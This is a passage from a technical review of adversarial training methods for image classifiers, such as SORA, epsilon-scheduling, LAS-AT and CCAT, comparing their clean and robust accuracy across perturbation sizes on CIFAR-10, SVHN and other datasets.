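| GradAlign | 81.9% / 48.1% | 73.3% / 50.6% | 61.3% / 46.7% |
| N-FGSM | 80.6% / 48.1% | 71.5% / 50.2% | 63.2% / 46.5% |

MultiGrad computes gradients at several random points around the image. GradAlign adds a penalty that keeps gradients near an image pointing the same way, and takes about three times as much compute as FGSM. N-FGSM first moves each pixel by random noise of up to 2ε, then takes an FGSM step of size ε without the projection.

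FGSM with a random start lost all its robustness when the training perturbation size rose from 8/255 to 12/255. The test attack was smaller than the training limit, so the network had become vulnerable to perturbations within its training range. For GradAlign and N-FGSM, training at 12/255 raised accuracy against 8/255 attacks by 2 to 2.5 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 9 points. Training at 16/255 removed that gain and lowered clean accuracy by another 8 to 12 points. If the expected attack is 8/255, a much larger training size therefore sacrifices too much clean accuracy for little or no added robustness, even when training stays stable.

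The perturbation size at which collapse begins varies with the network and the data. With plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network collapsed at 8/255, while VGG-16, which has a different architecture, kept 44.0% accuracy at 8/255 and collapsed at 10/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM gave 25.9% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 0.08% at 6/255.

In a more recent comparison over a wider range of training sizes, *SORA* reports clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD for CIFAR-10 networks trained at four sizes. It doesn't state the size of the test attack, but each network was probably tested at its own training size, because the results at the larger sizes are too low for a test fixed at 8/255.

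| Training method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6% / 61.5% | 87.3% / 41.9% | 86.9% / 12.1% | 83.9% / 8.9% |
| MultiGrad | 87.6% / 66.5% | 80.6% / 43.3% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 74.9% / 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 87.4% / 66.4% | 79.1% / 48.7% | 69.4% / 37.5% | 61.2% / 29.2% |
| SORA | 87.9% / 66.9% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 27.1% |

The two methods that stayed stable lost 20 to 26 points of clean accuracy between perturbation sizes of 4/255 and 16/255. ATAS, which adapts its step size to the size of the gradient, kept its clean accuracy but lost most of its robustness. Its results at 12/255 varied widely across repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

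### Random pixel sizes and attacks above the training limit

SORA also randomises perturbation sizes. It starts at a random point within ε, draws a separate step size for each pixel between 0 and a maximum α*, and moves the pixel by that amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. It sets α* based on how much the gradient changed over the previous batch's perturbations, up to a limit of 2ε. If the gradient changed a lot, the loss surface is probably curved, so SORA shortens the next steps.

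*SORA* argues that one-step training at a fixed size lets a network learn to resist only perturbations of that size, which it calls epsilon overfitting. Random sizes are meant to prevent this, but the paper's ablation gives them mixed support. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images on which one-step training often collapses, the full method had 45.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Using the same step size for every pixel gave 45.4%. Dropping the adaptive maximum, which limits the step size when the loss is curved, gave 17.2%. On that dataset, the adaptive maximum mattered far more than the random draws.

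On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its limit almost throughout, so the method amounted to drawing each pixel's step uniformly between 0 and 2ε. *SORA* tested networks trained at its default of 8/255 with PGD attacks both below and above that size:

| Training method | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 71.8% | 62.7% | 41.9% | 24.4% | 10.6% |
| N-FGSM | 69.1% | 61.4% | 44.3% | 27.9% | 14.2% |
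| SORA | 69.0% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 28.5% | 14.2% |
| Ten-step PGD | 70.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |
| TRADES | 69.1% | 61.2% | 45.9% | 32.6% | 20.1% |

TRADES is a multi-step method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and adversarial images. TRADES and ordinary PGD training, both with a fixed ε, did better at 17/255 than N-FGSM and SORA, the two methods with random variation. N-FGSM and SORA can each move a pixel by as much as 24/255 in training, but only some pixels in an image move that far, and the average push in the harmful direction is still about 8/255. Random variation across pixels is therefore a weak substitute for a larger perturbation of the whole image.

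Training at a larger perturbation size had a bigger effect. N-FGSM trained at 16/255 had 29.2% accuracy in the earlier table, about twice what the version trained at 8/255 had at 17/255, but its clean accuracy was 18 points lower.

### Epsilon-scheduling for pretrained networks

A rising schedule has a clearer advantage when the network has already learned from clean images. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuning, in which a network trained on a large general dataset is trained further on a smaller, specialised one. Most publicly available pretrained networks were not trained adversarially, so the trainer has to teach the new task and robustness together.

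Adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed ε often worked poorly. Even at 1/255, clean accuracy could be 14 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and at 4/255 the drop was at least 10 points. In the worst cases, the network hardly learned the task. Ngnawé and colleagues call this problem suboptimal transfer.

The loss of accuracy was traced to a delay at the start of training. Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy from the first epoch. With a fixed perturbation size of 4/255, validation accuracy passed 5% only around epoch 10 of 50 on a dataset of varied objects, around epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft variants. The length of the delay correlated strongly with the final loss of accuracy, but the correlation alone doesn't establish that the delay caused the loss.

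Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, postpones the adversarial images. If ε_g is the target size and t the epoch, the training size is

- ε(t) = 0 for t < 12
- ε(t) = ε_g · (t − 12)/25 for 12 ≤ t < 37
- ε(t) = ε_g for t ≥ 37

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning, and the last 13 epochs use the full target perturbation size. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the two epochs at which the schedule changes based on the network and task where training with a fixed size had failed most severely, then used the same epochs for every network and task.

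They tested six pretrained networks: two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, two convolutional networks, and one more of each kind pretrained to match images with captions. They trained against seven-step Auto-PGD and tested against ten-step Auto-PGD. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for training with a fixed perturbation size and reused them for the schedule, so the tuning did not favour the schedule, their own method.

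Alongside clean and robust accuracy they report expected robustness, the average accuracy over all sizes up to the target:

Acc[0, ε_g] = (1/ε_g) ∫₀^ε_g Acc(ε) dε

They approximate the integral by testing at every multiple of 1/255. The table shows averages over the six networks for a target of 8/255. Each cell lists the result of fixed training first and that of the schedule second.

| Task | Clean | At 8/255 | Expected robustness |
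|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft variants | 2.6% → 64.8% | 1.8% → 20.5% | 2.1% → 41.3% |
| Car models | 4.7% → 77.3% | 2.5% → 28.5% | 3.5% → 54.2% |
| Bird species | 19.5% → 70.2% | 5.3% → 17.4% | 11.4% → 42.3% |
| Dog breeds | 20.0% → 59.0% | 5.7% → 8.6% | 12.0% → 30.1% |
| Varied objects | 50.4% → 75.5% | 25.7% → 33.6% | 37.5% → 54.5% |

The schedule raised clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations of network and task, both at 8/255 and at a target of 4/255. It improved robust accuracy at the target less consistently. At 4/255, fixed training gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 combinations, mostly on the dog breeds and the varied objects, where fixed training had not failed outright.

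The gains persisted under AutoAttack in the cases where Ngnawé and colleagues ran it. For Swin, one of the transformers, AutoAttack lowered the scheduled network's accuracy at 8/255 only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.9% on cars and from 22.4% to 21.5% on aircraft.

Expected robustness can rise even when accuracy at the target size falls. On dog breeds at 4/255, the schedule lowered one transformer's robust accuracy from 20.0% to 15.7% but raised its expected robustness from 36.9% to 41.6%, because its clean accuracy was higher. A network whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to zero as perturbations grow to the target size has the same expected robustness, 40%, as one that stays at 40% throughout. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the average describes a more realistic situation, in which only some inputs are altered and by varying amounts. But an attacker who is free to use the full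 ε has no reason to choose a smaller perturbation, so accuracy at the target size matters more against such an attacker.

All the reported tests also use perturbations no larger than the target size. They show that a rising schedule can make training at a given size succeed, but not whether the network withstands larger perturbations.

The benefit is less consistent for networks trained from scratch. Ngnawé and colleagues' review of earlier work notes that raising ε linearly brought limited gains in residual networks but improved both clean and robust accuracy in vision transformers. In another study they reviewed, it helped only at a large ε of 24/255.

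### Rising and random sizes compared

Ngnawé and colleagues also compared their schedule directly with random sizes. In the random version they drew ε uniformly between 0 and the target once per epoch. These are some of their results for a target of 8/255, with clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy:

| Network and task | Fixed ε | Random ε | Rising ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft | 4.2% / 2.7% | 7.8% / 2.0% | 69.2% / 22.4% |
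| Swin, cars | 13.2% / 5.6% | 53.7% / 11.3% | 78.0% / 23.5% |
| Swin, varied objects | 68.9% / 38.1% | 76.7% / 37.3% | 80.3% / 38.7% |
| ResNet-50, varied objects | 53.6% / 26.8% | 67.6% / 22.0% | 67.6% / 23.0% |
| Caption-trained ConvNeXt, cars | 1.3% / 1.1% | 3.5% / 1.3% | 90.0% / 55.2% |

Random sizes usually improved clean accuracy, but on the harder tasks they were far behind the rising schedule. Ngnawé and colleagues attribute this to large perturbations early in training, since the average random draw is half the target. But their own schedule also averages exactly half the target (12 epochs at zero, 25 with a mean of 0.48 of the target, and 13 at full size), so the average size cannot explain the difference. The order of the sizes can, because random draws have an 87.5% chance of exceeding half the target in at least one of the first three epochs, when the rising schedule is still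 at zero.

The two schedules also differ in how often they use each size, because the rising schedule spends half of training at either zero or the full target. Training on the rising schedule's 50 sizes in shuffled order would separate the effect of how often each size is used from the effect of the order.

Changing the turning points shows how much the beginning and end of the schedule matter. These results are for Swin on cars, again with a target of 8/255.

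| ε starts to rise | ε reaches the target | Clean | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 0 | Epoch 50 | 75.4% | 19.9% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 12 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 30 | 78.1% | 26.6% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 37 | 78.0% | 23.5% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 50 | 81.1% | 16.6% |

Jumping from clean images to perturbations of 8/255 at epoch 12 made the network lose what it had learned, and it never recovered. Shaeiri and colleagues similarly found that weights from ordinary training are a poor starting point for training with a large ε. Their jump from 8/255 to 16/255 worked because the network was already robust at 8/255.

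The last epochs determine the balance between clean and robust accuracy. When ε reached the target at epoch 30, the network trained at the target for 20 epochs and reached 26.6% robust accuracy. When ε was still rising at the end of training, robust accuracy was 10 points lower and clean accuracy was 3 points higher. If ε is drawn at random each epoch, this balance depends on chance, and in one run in eight ε would be below half the target for all of the last three epochs.

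A rising schedule should not make a network forget smaller perturbations, because the larger size still allows them. The network that Shaeiri and colleagues extended to 16/255 became slightly more accurate at 8/255. Forgetting is a greater risk at the start of the schedule, because the network may already be robust and it trains only on clean images. Ngnawé and colleagues applied their schedule to pretrained networks that had already been adversarially trained. For a robust ConvNeXt on aircraft with a target of 4/255, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 78.3% to 80.2% but lowered robust accuracy from 62.0% to 49.7%. The 12 clean epochs probably undid some of the earlier training, much as the networks studied by Cai and colleagues forgot weaker attacks when trained on longer ones.

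When the perturbation size is drawn separately for each image, as in the 2016 ImageNet recipe, almost every batch contains both small and large perturbations. This protects against forgetting and makes the final epochs predictable, but it also includes large perturbations from the first adversarial batch. Kurakin and colleagues partly avoided this by starting with clean images alone. A trainer could also raise the upper limit of the draw over time, so that early batches contain only small perturbations and later ones contain the whole range.

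## Choosing the attack for each image

A randomised schedule chooses the perturbation size by chance, regardless of how hard the image is for the network to classify. Several methods instead choose the perturbation to suit each image. On CIFAR-10, the better ones raise accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 by about 2 percentage points over training at a fixed size, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. A one-line formula for choosing the perturbation works about as well as a second neural network trained to choose it. But the experiments lack a clear comparison with random draws from the same values, so some of the gain may come simply from varying the perturbation.

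### LAS-AT

*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains two networks against each other, a classifier (the target network) and a strategy network. The strategy network, an 18-layer ResNet, takes a clean image and outputs separate sets of probabilities for ε (3 to 15 pixel levels), the step size (1 to 6) and the number of steps (3 to 15). For each image, the training program draws a value from each set and runs PGD on the classifier with those values.

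LAS-AT still randomises the attack schedule, but the distribution depends on the image and changes during training. If all the values are whole numbers, there are 1,014 combinations of ε, step size and step count. When the attack starts from the clean image, only 11% of these combinations have steps too few or too small to reach ε, so varying the step count has little effect on the perturbation size.

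The strategy network receives only the clean image, not the classifier's output, so it must learn during training which attacks suit which images.

This learning can't use ordinary gradients, because a choice such as "seven steps" is discrete and has no derivative. Jia and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that needs only a score for each choice:

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σₙ Sₙ · ∇ log p(aₙ | xₙ)

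Here J is the expected score, aₙ is the strategy drawn for image xₙ, p is the probability the strategy network assigned to aₙ, Sₙ is the score of aₙ, and N is the number of images in the batch. Each update makes high-scoring strategies more probable relative to low-scoring ones.

The score has three parts:

S = L₁ + 2 · L₂ + 4 · L₃

L₁ is the classifier's loss on the attacked image. To compute L₂ and L₃, the program updates the classifier once on the attacked images. L₂ is the negative of the updated classifier's loss under a reference attack (ten-step PGD at ε = 8), and L₃ is the negative of its loss on the clean image.

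L₁ alone would always favour the strongest attack. The other terms penalise attacks that make the classifier worse at ordinary images or less robust at ε = 8. If two strategies give the same L₂, the one with an L₁ 0.8 higher scores better only if its clean loss is less than 0.2 above the other's.

The restraint may be weak in practice, because one update changes a classifier very little. With L₁ alone, an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network had 81.8% clean accuracy and 49.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.3% and 49.9% with all three terms.

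### Results and cost

Jia and colleagues added the strategy network to three existing training methods and kept each method's other settings. One method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), also changes the classifier's weights during training in the direction that raises the loss. The table shows results for a 34-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8.

| Base method | Attack settings | Clean | 50-step PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
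|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Fixed | 85.17% | 54.88% | 53.91% | 51.69% |
| PGD | Chosen | 86.23% | 56.12% | 55.73% | 53.58% |
| TRADES | Fixed | 85.72% | 55.90% | 53.87% | 53.40% |
| TRADES | Chosen | 85.24% | 56.80% | 55.45% | 54.15% |
| AWP | Fixed | 85.57% | 57.92% | 56.03% | 53.90% |
| AWP | Chosen | 87.74% | 59.79% | 58.22% | 55.52% |

The gains are modest, at 0.8 to 1.9 points, but they were measured under AutoAttack, the strongest attack in the table. AutoAttack accuracy also rose from 13.8% to 16.7% on Tiny ImageNet, and Jia and colleagues report an increase from 15.2% to 16.6% on ImageNet.

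The same paper also reports a larger gain over figures taken from earlier papers, but this comparison is less informative because the training recipes differed. LAS-AT had 55.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, about ten points more than Mądry and colleagues' network and well above the curriculum, dynamic and friendly methods. Jia and colleagues' own fixed-attack network, which they stopped training before it overfitted, had 55.1% under the same attack, so most of the ten points came from a better training recipe.

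The strategy network can choose larger perturbations and more steps than the baselines use, so the gain might come from stronger attacks rather than from choosing an attack for each image. Jia and colleagues checked this by training 18-layer AWP networks with the settings fixed at the top of the allowed range.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 8, 10 steps | 80.72% | 49.44% |
| ε = 8, 15 steps | 80.13% | 49.62% |
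| ε = 15, 10 steps | 66.73% | 47.03% |
| Chosen settings | 83.03% | 50.77% |

A fixed ε of 15 was worse on both counts, which rules out the simplest explanation. A fixed ε of 10 or a plain rising schedule might still have matched LAS-AT.

The advantage may also disappear when the training setup changes. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained the combination of LAS-AT and AWP on the same type of network for 110 epochs instead of 200. The retrained network reached 49.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as Jia and colleagues had reported for AWP with fixed settings.

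Training took 365 minutes with the strategy network, 40% longer than the 261 minutes without it. To limit training time, the strategy network is updated only once for every 40 classifier updates. Updating it at every classifier update took 1,378 minutes and gave slightly lower robust accuracy.

### How the choices change during training

At the start of training, the strategy network's choices of ε covered the whole range from 3 to 15. Small values then became rarer, and by the end most of its choices were a few large values, so LAS-AT in effect learned a schedule of increasing ε.

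Jia and colleagues attribute the change to the classifier's growing robustness, since weak attacks fool it early on but only strong ones do later. A simpler explanation, which could account for part of the gradual rise, is that the strategy network learns slowly. L₁ favours large perturbations from the beginning, because a larger ε allows at least as high a loss at every stage, but the network updates only about ten times per epoch on CIFAR-10 (once for every 40 batches of 128 images).

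If most of the benefit comes from increasing the perturbation size during training, the strategy network may not need the image as input. For the three images that Jia and colleagues plotted, the chosen size grew during training. They did not test a version that gives every image the same distribution.

### Chance as a comparison

To isolate the value of choosing the attack for each image, an experiment could train one network with LAS-AT and another with strategies drawn at random from the same values, then compare them under AutoAttack. A second control could shuffle LAS-AT's choices among the images in each batch, which would preserve the distribution of sizes and its change over time but break the link between image and attack.

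Jia and colleagues came close to making the first comparison. They compared LAS-AT with random search over the same ranges and with two automatic methods for tuning settings, and LAS-AT was the most robust under every attack. But they do not say whether random search drew a new strategy for each image or used one for the whole run. Random search usually means the latter, in which case the result is little evidence about randomised training.

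*A2* (2022), which trains an attacker to combine attack operations and step sizes, found that random combinations were much less effective than learned ones early in training. This result is about attack strength, and a stronger training attack does not always produce a more robust network, as the fixed ε of 15 showed.

### Raising ε until the attack succeeds

Training can also set the perturbation size according to how well each image resists attack, without a second network. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) proposed such a rule in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. It was meant to soften what they call the robustness cliff, a sharp drop in accuracy when an attacker's limit is slightly larger than the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network shows this drop.

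The rule replaces the fixed ε with a range:

1. Start PGD at the smallest size, ε_min.
2. After every five steps without success, multiply ε by a constant.
3. Stop when the classifier gets the image wrong, or after 50 steps, when ε has reached ε_max.

The rule resembles friendly adversarial training, but if the network still classifies an image correctly under attack, the rule increases the perturbation size as well as the number of steps. Perturbation sizes therefore rise as the network becomes more robust.

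Wong and colleagues measured perturbation size by Wasserstein distance, the amount of brightness moved between pixels multiplied by the distance it moves, instead of by the change to each pixel. A radius of 0.1 allows an attacker to move 10% of an image's total brightness by one pixel. On CIFAR-10, the training radius started at 0.01 and grew by a factor of 1.5 at a time, to a maximum of 0.38.

If the network first becomes vulnerable on an image at a radius of 0.03, the attack fails at 0.01, 0.015 and 0.023, then can succeed between steps 16 and 20 at a radius of 0.034. The network trains on that version of the image instead of one perturbed at 0.38, which might look nothing like its label. The rule's other purpose is to extend training to large radii without forcing the network to learn from perturbations that no classifier could withstand.

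At a radius of 0.1, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 3% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 76%. On clean images, the ordinary network had 94.7% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 80.7%. Wong and colleagues didn't train a network at a fixed radius for comparison, so these figures show the benefit of adversarial training but not whether using a range of radii helped.

The CIFAR-10 test went beyond the training maximum, to a radius of 0.53. Wong and colleagues show accuracy at these radii only as a curve, and they include no network trained at a fixed radius to show whether its accuracy would drop more sharply. On MNIST, the test stopped at a radius of 2, just below the training maximum of 2.1.

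Wong and colleagues' attack may also have been too weak. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduced better attacks for the same distance measure. Under these attacks, an MNIST network trained with Wong and colleagues' attack method had 0.6% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, while one trained with a stronger method had 59.7%.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) applies a similar idea to pixel changes by keeping a separate ε for each training image. After a warm-up with the same ε for all images, it lowers an image's ε when PGD succeeds and raises it when PGD fails, which keeps the perturbed image near the edge of its class. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, notes that this reduced the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy but slightly lowered robustness.

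### Setting ε from the classifier's confidence

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, compute ε directly from the classifier's output on the clean image, without a search. Their margin rule is

εᵢ = 8/255 · exp(0.58 · d)

where d is the probability given to the correct class minus the highest probability given to any wrong one. An image that the classifier gets right receives more than 8/255, and one that it gets wrong receives less.

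The argument for the rule relies on a linear approximation, in which an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the size of the gradient. Images with a high loss tend to have large gradients, so the same ε raises their loss more. An image with a low loss therefore needs a larger perturbation to have a comparable effect on training.

A second rule replaces d with a measure of spread, the root-mean-square difference between the correct class's probability and those of all the classes, and uses 0.62 instead of 0.58. The table shows both rules applied to four invented images. There are ten classes, and any remaining probability is divided equally among the other eight.

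| Image | Correct class | Best wrong class | ε, margin rule | ε, spread rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 70% | 20% | 10.7/255 | 11.9/255 |
| Undecided | 10% | 10% | 8.0/255 | 8.0/255 |
| Misclassified | 20% | 60% | 6.3/255 | 9.1/255 |
| Misclassified with certainty | 0% | 100% | 4.5/255 | 9.7/255 |

The spread rule never sets the perturbation size below 8/255, and it gives a badly misclassified image a larger perturbation than an undecided one. This contradicts the idea behind the rule, yet it performed almost as well as the margin rule. On a 34-layer CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.9% with a fixed size to 54.2% with the margin rule and 54.1% with the spread rule, while clean accuracy stayed between 86% and 87% in all three cases. The gain therefore does not depend on giving misclassified images smaller perturbations.

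These results match or slightly exceed those of LAS-AT, which gained 1.9 points on the same type of network. When each method was combined with AWP, the margin rule reached 56.0% under AutoAttack and LAS-AT reached 55.5%, from nearly identical baselines. The margin rule needs only the classifier's prediction on the clean image, whereas LAS-AT adds 40% to the training time.

The method starts with a warm-up that uses a fixed perturbation size of 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs. The warm-up mainly protects clean accuracy. Without it, the margin rule had 84.4% clean accuracy and 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack.

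Fakorede and colleagues also varied the constant in the margin rule. At 0.1, every image gets a perturbation size between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255, so training after the warm-up is nearly uniform. The resulting network had 88.9% clean accuracy and 51.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Raising the constant to 0.58 increased AutoAttack accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. At 1.2, accuracy under 20-step PGD was still rising but AutoAttack accuracy had fallen to 53.5%, which suggests some gradient masking. The constant of 0.58 had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the nine they tried, so the reported gain may be slightly too high.

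A larger constant also raises the average perturbation, because most training images have a positive margin. Fakorede and colleagues did not test a uniform perturbation size of 10/255 after the warm-up, or the same sizes assigned at random, so the gain could come partly from larger perturbations rather than from matching them to images, as with LAS-AT.

The size of each image's perturbation seems to matter. MMA, an earlier method, trains on the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. In Fakorede and colleagues' comparison, it had 57.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 44.5% under AutoAttack, well below ordinary adversarial training. The margin rule pushes easy images beyond the edge of their class.

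The same paper has some evidence on the robustness cliff. These are accuracies under 20-step PGD at four sizes:

| Training | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 8/255 | 64.5% | 56.1% | 49.6% | 45.3% |
| Margin rule | 67.1% | 59.2% | 52.1% | 48.8% |

The fixed-size network loses 8 points of accuracy between 6/255 and 8/255 and less over each of the next two intervals, so its accuracy does not drop sharply when attacks exceed its training size. The margin rule raises accuracy by 2.5 to 3.5 points at every size tested. But it allows perturbations of up to 14.3/255 in training, so even the largest test attack is within its training range.

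### Which images can take a larger perturbation

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues bears more directly on whether to choose which images get larger perturbations or leave it to chance. They trained with a one-step attack and divided each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images into four groups by the classifier's confidence, then raised ε to 16/255 for one group and kept it at 8/255 for the others. They varied which group got the larger ε, but the number of large perturbations stayed the same.

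High-confidence images tolerated the larger perturbation size, but training was prone to catastrophic overfitting when low-confidence images received it instead. This is good evidence that, at least in one-step training, it matters which images get large perturbations. A random draw gives them to low-confidence images as often as to any others. Random sizes can still keep one-step training stable if they only shrink the perturbation, as *Make Some Noise* did.

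Reducing the perturbation size for hard images also helped. With images divided more finely, into 32 groups, lowering ε to 4/255 for just the four least confident images in each batch raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and accuracy under ten-step PGD by 0.5 points. Differences this small could vary between runs.

Zhao and colleagues used these findings to build a method that changes the attack for only a few images in each batch. About eight of the images with the highest confidence get a perturbation size close to 12/255, about eight of those with the lowest get one close to 4/255, and the rest stay at 8/255. The method also changes the training labels and adds a smoothing penalty. The full method had 59.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD, but accuracy under PGD can overstate robustness. MART, a multi-step method in the same comparison, had 53.5% under that attack and 47.7% under AutoAttack.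 Every attack in the evaluation used 8/255, as did those on LAS-AT, so neither method was tested on perturbations larger than its training maximum.

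## Lowering confidence as perturbations grow

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) trains a network to become unsure under attack, so that it can reject attacked images, whereas all the schedules so far train it to give the correct label. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, designed the method for attacks outside the training range, including larger perturbations. On SVHN, they doubled the perturbation size and measured an error of 53% after rejection, compared with 88% for ordinary adversarial training. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, later repeated the training, used stronger attacks and measured an error of 94.5%.

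Ordinary adversarial training rewards high confidence in the correct label up to the edge of the allowed perturbation range. Stutz and colleagues suggest this is why robustness ends there. A network cannot sensibly extend a confident label in every direction, because a large enough change leads to images of other classes, but equal probabilities for all classes are a reasonable prediction almost anywhere.

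The paper offers this as a hypothesis and supports it with plots of a network's confidence as a perturbation grows. In these plots, an ordinary adversarially trained network switched from one confident label to another, often just beyond ε. A CCAT network usually reached nearly equal probabilities across labels at small perturbations and kept them beyond ε.

### The training target

Each training update has four steps:

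1. Take a batch of 100 images and attack half of them, leaving the rest clean.
2. For each attacked image, search within ε for the perturbation δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability.
3. Set the target probabilities according to the size of that perturbation.
4. Update the weights on the clean images with their true labels and the attacked images with their new targets.

The attack in step 2 maximises

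max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ)

where f_k is the probability the network gives to class k. Ordinary PGD training minimises the probability of the correct class instead. The search takes 40 steps and starts either from the clean image or from a random perturbation whose size is uniform between 0 and ε.

The target in step 3 is a blend of the true label and equal probabilities:

target = λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for each class), with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

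K is the number of classes, and ρ sets how quickly the true label fades. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10. For an image in a ten-class dataset, the targets are:

| Perturbation size | λ | Correct class | Each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 5% of ε | 0.60 | 63.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% of ε | 0.35 | 41.4% | 6.5% |
| Half of ε | 0.001 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Full ε | 0 | 10% | 10% |

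The target is practically uniform once the perturbation reaches half the training size. With ρ = 1, the correct class would still have 55% of the probability at that point. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, larger values of ρ usually gave better results.

When a perturbation is at full size, the network minimizes its loss by giving every class equal probability, so heavily perturbed images teach it almost nothing about which class is which. It has to learn that from the clean half of the batch. In ordinary adversarial training, equal probabilities don't minimize the loss, but a network can get stuck predicting them at a large ε.

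Lower confidence can also remove a conflict between neighbouring images. Stutz and colleagues analysed a problem with two images, exactly ε apart and with different labels. If 70% of the data are copies of the first image, the best classifier under ordinary adversarial training gets the other 30% wrong, whether or not training includes clean images. The best classifier under CCAT gets both images right, because it isn't trained to give two confident labels to the same region.

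CCAT has a different aim from a randomised schedule, which trains the network to label an image correctly at whatever perturbation size is drawn, such as ε = 16. CCAT keeps the limit fixed and never requires a correct label on a heavily perturbed image. Both methods rely on the network generalising beyond the largest perturbation used in training, but CCAT needs only low confidence to generalise. However, its users have to accept a classifier that sometimes gives no answer.

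### Error after rejection

At test time, the classifier rejects any image whose most probable class falls below a confidence threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold using 1,000 held-out clean images and no adversarial examples, so that at least 99% of the correctly classified clean images pass. The threshold was about 0.6 for the SVHN network and 0.85 for the MNIST network.

The rule also rejects some clean images that the network would have misclassified. On SVHN, clean error fell from 2.9% to 2.1%, which implies that the rule rejected about 1.8% of all clean images.

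Error after rejection is the number of images for which the network accepts a wrong answer on the clean or attacked version, divided by the number for which it accepts at least one version. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean images correctly and accepts them all. An attack changes every predicted label, but only 30 of the attacked images pass the confidence threshold. The error after rejection is 30%, although ordinary robust accuracy is zero.

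The real networks come close to this extreme. The table compares CCAT with adversarial training on half-clean batches, under the same confidence-raising attack. The attack uses the perturbation size used in training, ε = 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, or about 7.7 pixel levels.

| Dataset | Training | Error without rejection | Error after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ordinary adversarial | 56.9% | 54.9% |
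| SVHN | CCAT | 91.0% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 95.0% | 63.0% |

By the measure used in the earlier sections, the CCAT networks have only 9% and 5% robust accuracy. Almost all their protection comes from rejection, which barely helps the ordinary networks because their confidence is high on mistakes too. A threshold that rejects more inputs doesn't help them much either. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2022) let an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reject 5% of its correct clean answers, and accuracy under ten-step PGD rose only from 53.6% to 57.2%.

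CCAT's results come from changing the target, not the attack. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on the confidence-raising attack but kept the true labels, its error after rejection was within about 2.5 points of the ordinary network's on both datasets.

### Larger perturbations and other kinds of attack

The main results use the worst outcome for each image over seven attacks. All the networks in the table could reject images, with thresholds set by the same rule, and the figures are errors after rejection.

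| Dataset and perturbation size | Adversarial, half clean | Adversarial, no clean images | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (training size) | 1.7% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.9% |
| SVHN, 0.03 (training size) | 56.0% | 48.3% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, 0.06 | 88.4% | 87.1% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 (training size) | 62.7% | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.06 | 93.7% | 90.3% | 92.4% |

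CCAT had a large advantage at the bigger perturbation size on MNIST and SVHN, but none on CIFAR-10. A pretrained TRADES network did better there, with 81.0%, although it had about ten times as many weights. CCAT's clean error on CIFAR-10 before rejection was lower than that of half-clean adversarial training, at 10.1% compared with 16.6%.

Raising the confidence threshold to allow rejection of 5% of correctly classified clean examples, instead of 1%, reduced CCAT's error on SVHN from 53.1% to 42.2% at a perturbation size of 0.06. On CIFAR-10, the error fell only from 92.4% to 89.3%.

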